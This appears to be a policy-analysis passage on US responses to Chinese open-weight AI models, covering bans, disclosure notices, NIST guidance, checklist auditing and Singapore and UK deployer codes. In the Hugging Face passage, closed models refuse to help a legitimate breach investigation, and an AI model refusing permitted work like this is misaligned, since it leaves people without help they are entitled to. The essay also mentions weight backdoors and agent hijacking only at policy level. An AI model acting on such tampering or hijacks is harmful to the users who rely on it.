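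Smalley (2026) also reports, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, that the committees want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. Regular evaluations might include Qwen, which CAISI's reports have not covered, but an organisation choosing between Qwen and Llama would also need results for Llama.

The proposed bans would apply to federal systems, work on federal contracts and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees would also stop organisations from buying Chinese models with federal cybersecurity grants. An insurer with a federal health contract would have to keep these models out of that work but could apparently still use them for car claims. The rule on grants would matter more for commercial products that contain these models than for weights that a utility downloads for free, because the utility buys nothing.

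The bans could not work without the provenance standard. A contractor that wants to comply has to know which models its suppliers built on, and Rakuten AI 3.0 would have looked like a Japanese model. Every supplier would therefore have to document which models it built on, including American companies that did not build on a banned model.

Under other recommendations, CISA would coordinate reports of cyber incidents that involve AI, an independent board would investigate serious cases, and a dedicated channel would carry threat intelligence. These measures would partly meet the need for a way to warn other users of the same weights. But a model that leaves injuries out of claim summaries does not cause a cyber incident, so adopters might have nowhere to report it.

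The investigation did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or data leak at any of the three companies it examined. The committees argue for acting now because waiting could be expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee recalls in the report's foreword that Congress had to create a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American networks. Derivatives of a model are harder to trace than network equipment.

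### The plan to make companies disclose Chinese models

The Trump administration is considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed the idea, but Reuters could not establish whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Three people described it as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing.

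Disclosure imposes little burden and bans nothing. Without it, a guest who asks Airbnb's assistant for help cannot know which model is answering. The notice could also prompt a business customer to ask about testing. Representative Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, welcomed disclosure as an important step and pointed out that some risks remain even when an American company runs the model itself.

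However, a notice that gives only a model's country of origin would be poor evidence of safety. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved American service providers, and that its AI runs overwhelmingly on American models. A careless company that had downloaded Qwen from a stranger's account would post the same notice as Airbnb. A company that replaced a well-tested Chinese model with an untested American one could remove its notice even though its system had become worse. The notice would be more useful if it included the exact base model, its host and whether anyone had tested the adopter's copy.

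Publicity may also have less effect than officials hope. Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Whether cost will win over security

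Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will, as always, disregard security and safety to save money upfront. Huawei's history supports his view. A House committee warned about its equipment in 2012, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Open models appeal for the same reasons, and any harm may come later or fall on customers.

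Uren reads the committees' evidence differently and found it reassuring that the companies under investigation already appeared to be taking precautions, such as DoorDash's file checks and guardrails. They did so without a NIST guide for open models, which suggests that the measures are practical and that a large firm can see how they serve its interests.

But the committees picked these three companies, which were describing themselves to Congress. All three have engineers who know what a hash is. Montgomery's forecast is more convincing for organisations without such engineers. As a rough calculation, at an invented rate of $100 an hour, the 476 hours in the worked example cost $47,600. A company that saves $1 million a year by switching to an open model earns that back in about two and a half weeks. A small broker that saves $5,000 a year would need more than nine years, so it will skip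 most of the checks or keep paying a vendor.

The two views therefore mostly describe different adopters. A guide can help a careful company check models better and give its security team an argument when a manager wants to launch early. It will have little effect on a company that never intended to check, unless a customer or regulator asks for the results.

### Rules by origin or the same checks for every model

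Some lawmakers want to restrict models by country of origin. The CHINA FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar agencies from using AI made by companies with ties to foreign adversaries unless they got approval first, MeriTalk reports.

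The case for rules based on a model's origin rests on the limits of testing. If no scanner can rule out tampering in a model with 671 billion parameters, an adopter has to rely partly on who made it, and a developer in China must obey a government that might order it to tamper with a model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* stresses that these companies are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules, and that independent tests found their models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. Such a rule is also easy to follow, because even the small broker, which can't run a backdoor scan, can avoid the names on a list.

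The test results are weaker support than they appear, because CAISI compared DeepSeek mostly with closed American models. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. That is right about where the data goes, but it leaves out faults and backdoors in the weights.

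A better argument for uniform checks is that origin is hard to define. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. It argues that the law should treat technologies evenly and regulate conduct instead of code. Its example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, where an American developer's models did the damage and the victim used a Chinese model to investigate. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, explains that Hugging Face first tried leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A strict ban on Chinese models would have ruled out that option.

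Poisoned web pages and ordinary mistakes can affect developers in any country, which is another reason not to trust a model because of where it was made. A NIST guide should ask for the same file checks and task tests for every model. Adopters should then use a model's origin to decide how much more to check for hidden behaviour and how tightly to limit the model's access. An agency that handles defence secrets could still reasonably refuse all Chinese weights, because it has much more to lose than an insurer and foreign spies have far more reason to target it.

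How much a rule based on a model's origin would burden adopters also depends on the alternatives. Uren thinks American open models are "just not as good" as Chinese ones, and supports the committees' proposal for a national programme to build better ones with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and guaranteed federal customers. The Manhattan Institute suggests exempting American labs from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the labs would release capable open-weight models on a schedule, once these pass independent risk evaluations. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Representative Khanna also wants the United States to compete on open models. Adopters would gain from any of these plans if the new models came with published test results.

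### Binding rules and the burden on developers

Representative Josh Gottheimer considers voluntary testing too weak. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed the deadline. President Trump's order of 2 June lets developers choose whether to offer the government early access.

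Binding review before release makes particular sense for open weights, because nobody can recall a copy afterwards. The developers who most need checking are also the least likely to join a voluntary scheme. But the bill is about national security and would not show the insurer whether a model invents injuries. It would also be hard to enforce against a developer in China that publishes its weights there.

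Others worry about the burden on those who give models away or build on them. On 22 July 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter against cutting off access to foreign models. It cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who answered used open-weight models in their products. The letter is about bans, which go much further than guidance, but voluntary guidance can become compulsory in practice, as suppliers to the Defense Department found with 800-171. If 200 adopters of a university's free model each sent it a questionnaire because a NIST guide recommended it, a researcher who spent an hour on each would do five weeks of unpaid work.

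A guide can avoid most of this if it directs adopters to the developer's published documentation and makes adopters responsible for anything missing from it. The university would write one document and ignore the questionnaires. It might still lose users to better-documented rivals, but an adopter's claim to know what it is offering its customers is stronger than a developer's claim to be chosen without answering questions.

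### When a completed checklist stands in for evidence

The Defense Department's 95% figure is the share of contracts that contained a clause, not the share of suppliers that obeyed it. GAO notes that the department's inspector general found in 2019 that officials did not consistently track whether contractors carried out the requirements. A supplier that signed and did nothing could look the same on paper as one that had met every requirement. The department has since developed a certification scheme to verify compliance. Suppliers that sign falsely also risk legal action. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal customers.

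Weak testing is probably a bigger problem than outright lying. A company can honestly tick "tested for hijacking" after a test that reveals almost nothing about the risk. CAISI's experiments showed that an agent that resists most published attacks may still be hijacked by new ones, so two companies could test the same agent and give the same answer on a form, but have very different evidence for it. A manager who sees the tick may then let the agent handle payments it would otherwise not have been allowed to handle, which would leave the company less safe than it was without the checklist.

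NIST can reduce this by asking organisations to record which weights they tested, which attacks they used, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, instead of just answering yes or no. An auditor can check such a record without repeating all the work. Suppose the insurer reports that 300 summaries contained no serious errors, but its graders had overlooked serious errors in 30 of them. An auditor who regraded 30 summaries chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one with an error, and would need ten hours at 20 minutes per summary. Regrading can't reveal a poor choice of test claims, so someone who knows the business should also review which claims the insurer chose.

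### Small organisations

Lack of money and knowledge held back adoption of the Cybersecurity Framework too. FedScoop's *Agencies need to better track adoption of cyber framework in critical infrastructure* lists four obstacles GAO identified: limited resources, lack of knowledge, conflicting regulations and more urgent priorities. In Stanford HAI's survey, organisations most often named knowledge gaps (59%) and tight budgets (48%) as obstacles to responsible AI.

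A shorter document solves part of the problem. NIST published a quick-start guide for small businesses with the 2024 version of its Cybersecurity Framework, and could do the same for open models. The broker might get a page that tells it to download from the developer's official account, use a safe file format, give the model no tools and try it on 50 of its own documents. Many small firms will never download weights, because they buy finished software. They need questions to ask the seller, and larger customers and trade associations to ask the same questions, since a seller can easily ignore one broker.

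### Guidance for deployers in Singapore and Britain

Two other governments have written guidance for organisations that use AI. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a draft starter kit in May 2025 for testing applications built on language models. It covers four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, leaks of private data, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The kit advises on how to test for each risk, and developers can run tests with Moonshot, free software from Singapore. The insurer would find the kit closer to its needs than anything in NIST's general framework, because it deals with the finished application instead of the model alone. The kit gives little help with checking where a model's weights came from or whether they contain backdoors.

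The kit drew on a pilot in which Singapore paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot shows that companies will take part when a government finds them a tester, but not how many would follow the kit without that help. There is no known count of companies that do.

Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is also voluntary. It has 13 principles and specifies which apply to developers and which to "system operators", the organisations that deploy AI. Under the code, an operator that chooses a poorly documented model should assess the risk, add safeguards and be able to justify the choice in writing. Operators should also repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use. NIST could adopt both the written justification and the repeated evaluations. The justification is especially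 useful because adopters can still choose a poorly documented model, but someone has to take responsibility for the decision. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025, which customers can cite in contracts.

| | Singapore's starter kit | Britain's code |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Testing an application's answers | Securing an AI system from design to retirement |
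| Files and origin | Little | Supply chain security; written reasons for using poorly documented models |
| Tests | Specific methods for four risks | Requires testing but leaves the methods open |
| Known evidence of use | A pilot with 17 deployers | None for the code itself |

Cyber Essentials, an older British scheme, gives some idea of what to expect from the code. It began in 2014 and certifies that an organisation has five basic security controls. It is voluntary for most companies, but the government requires it for some contracts. In the government's 2024 survey, 12% of businesses had heard of it and 3% said they adhered to it. The government reports that certified organisations make 92% fewer insurance claims, though careful companies are more likely to get certified. If only 3% of businesses say they follow a scheme with five controls, a certificate and ten years of publicity, a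 long NIST document on open models will reach few small adopters directly. It would have a better chance of reaching them through the hubs, hosting companies and software sellers that supply their models.
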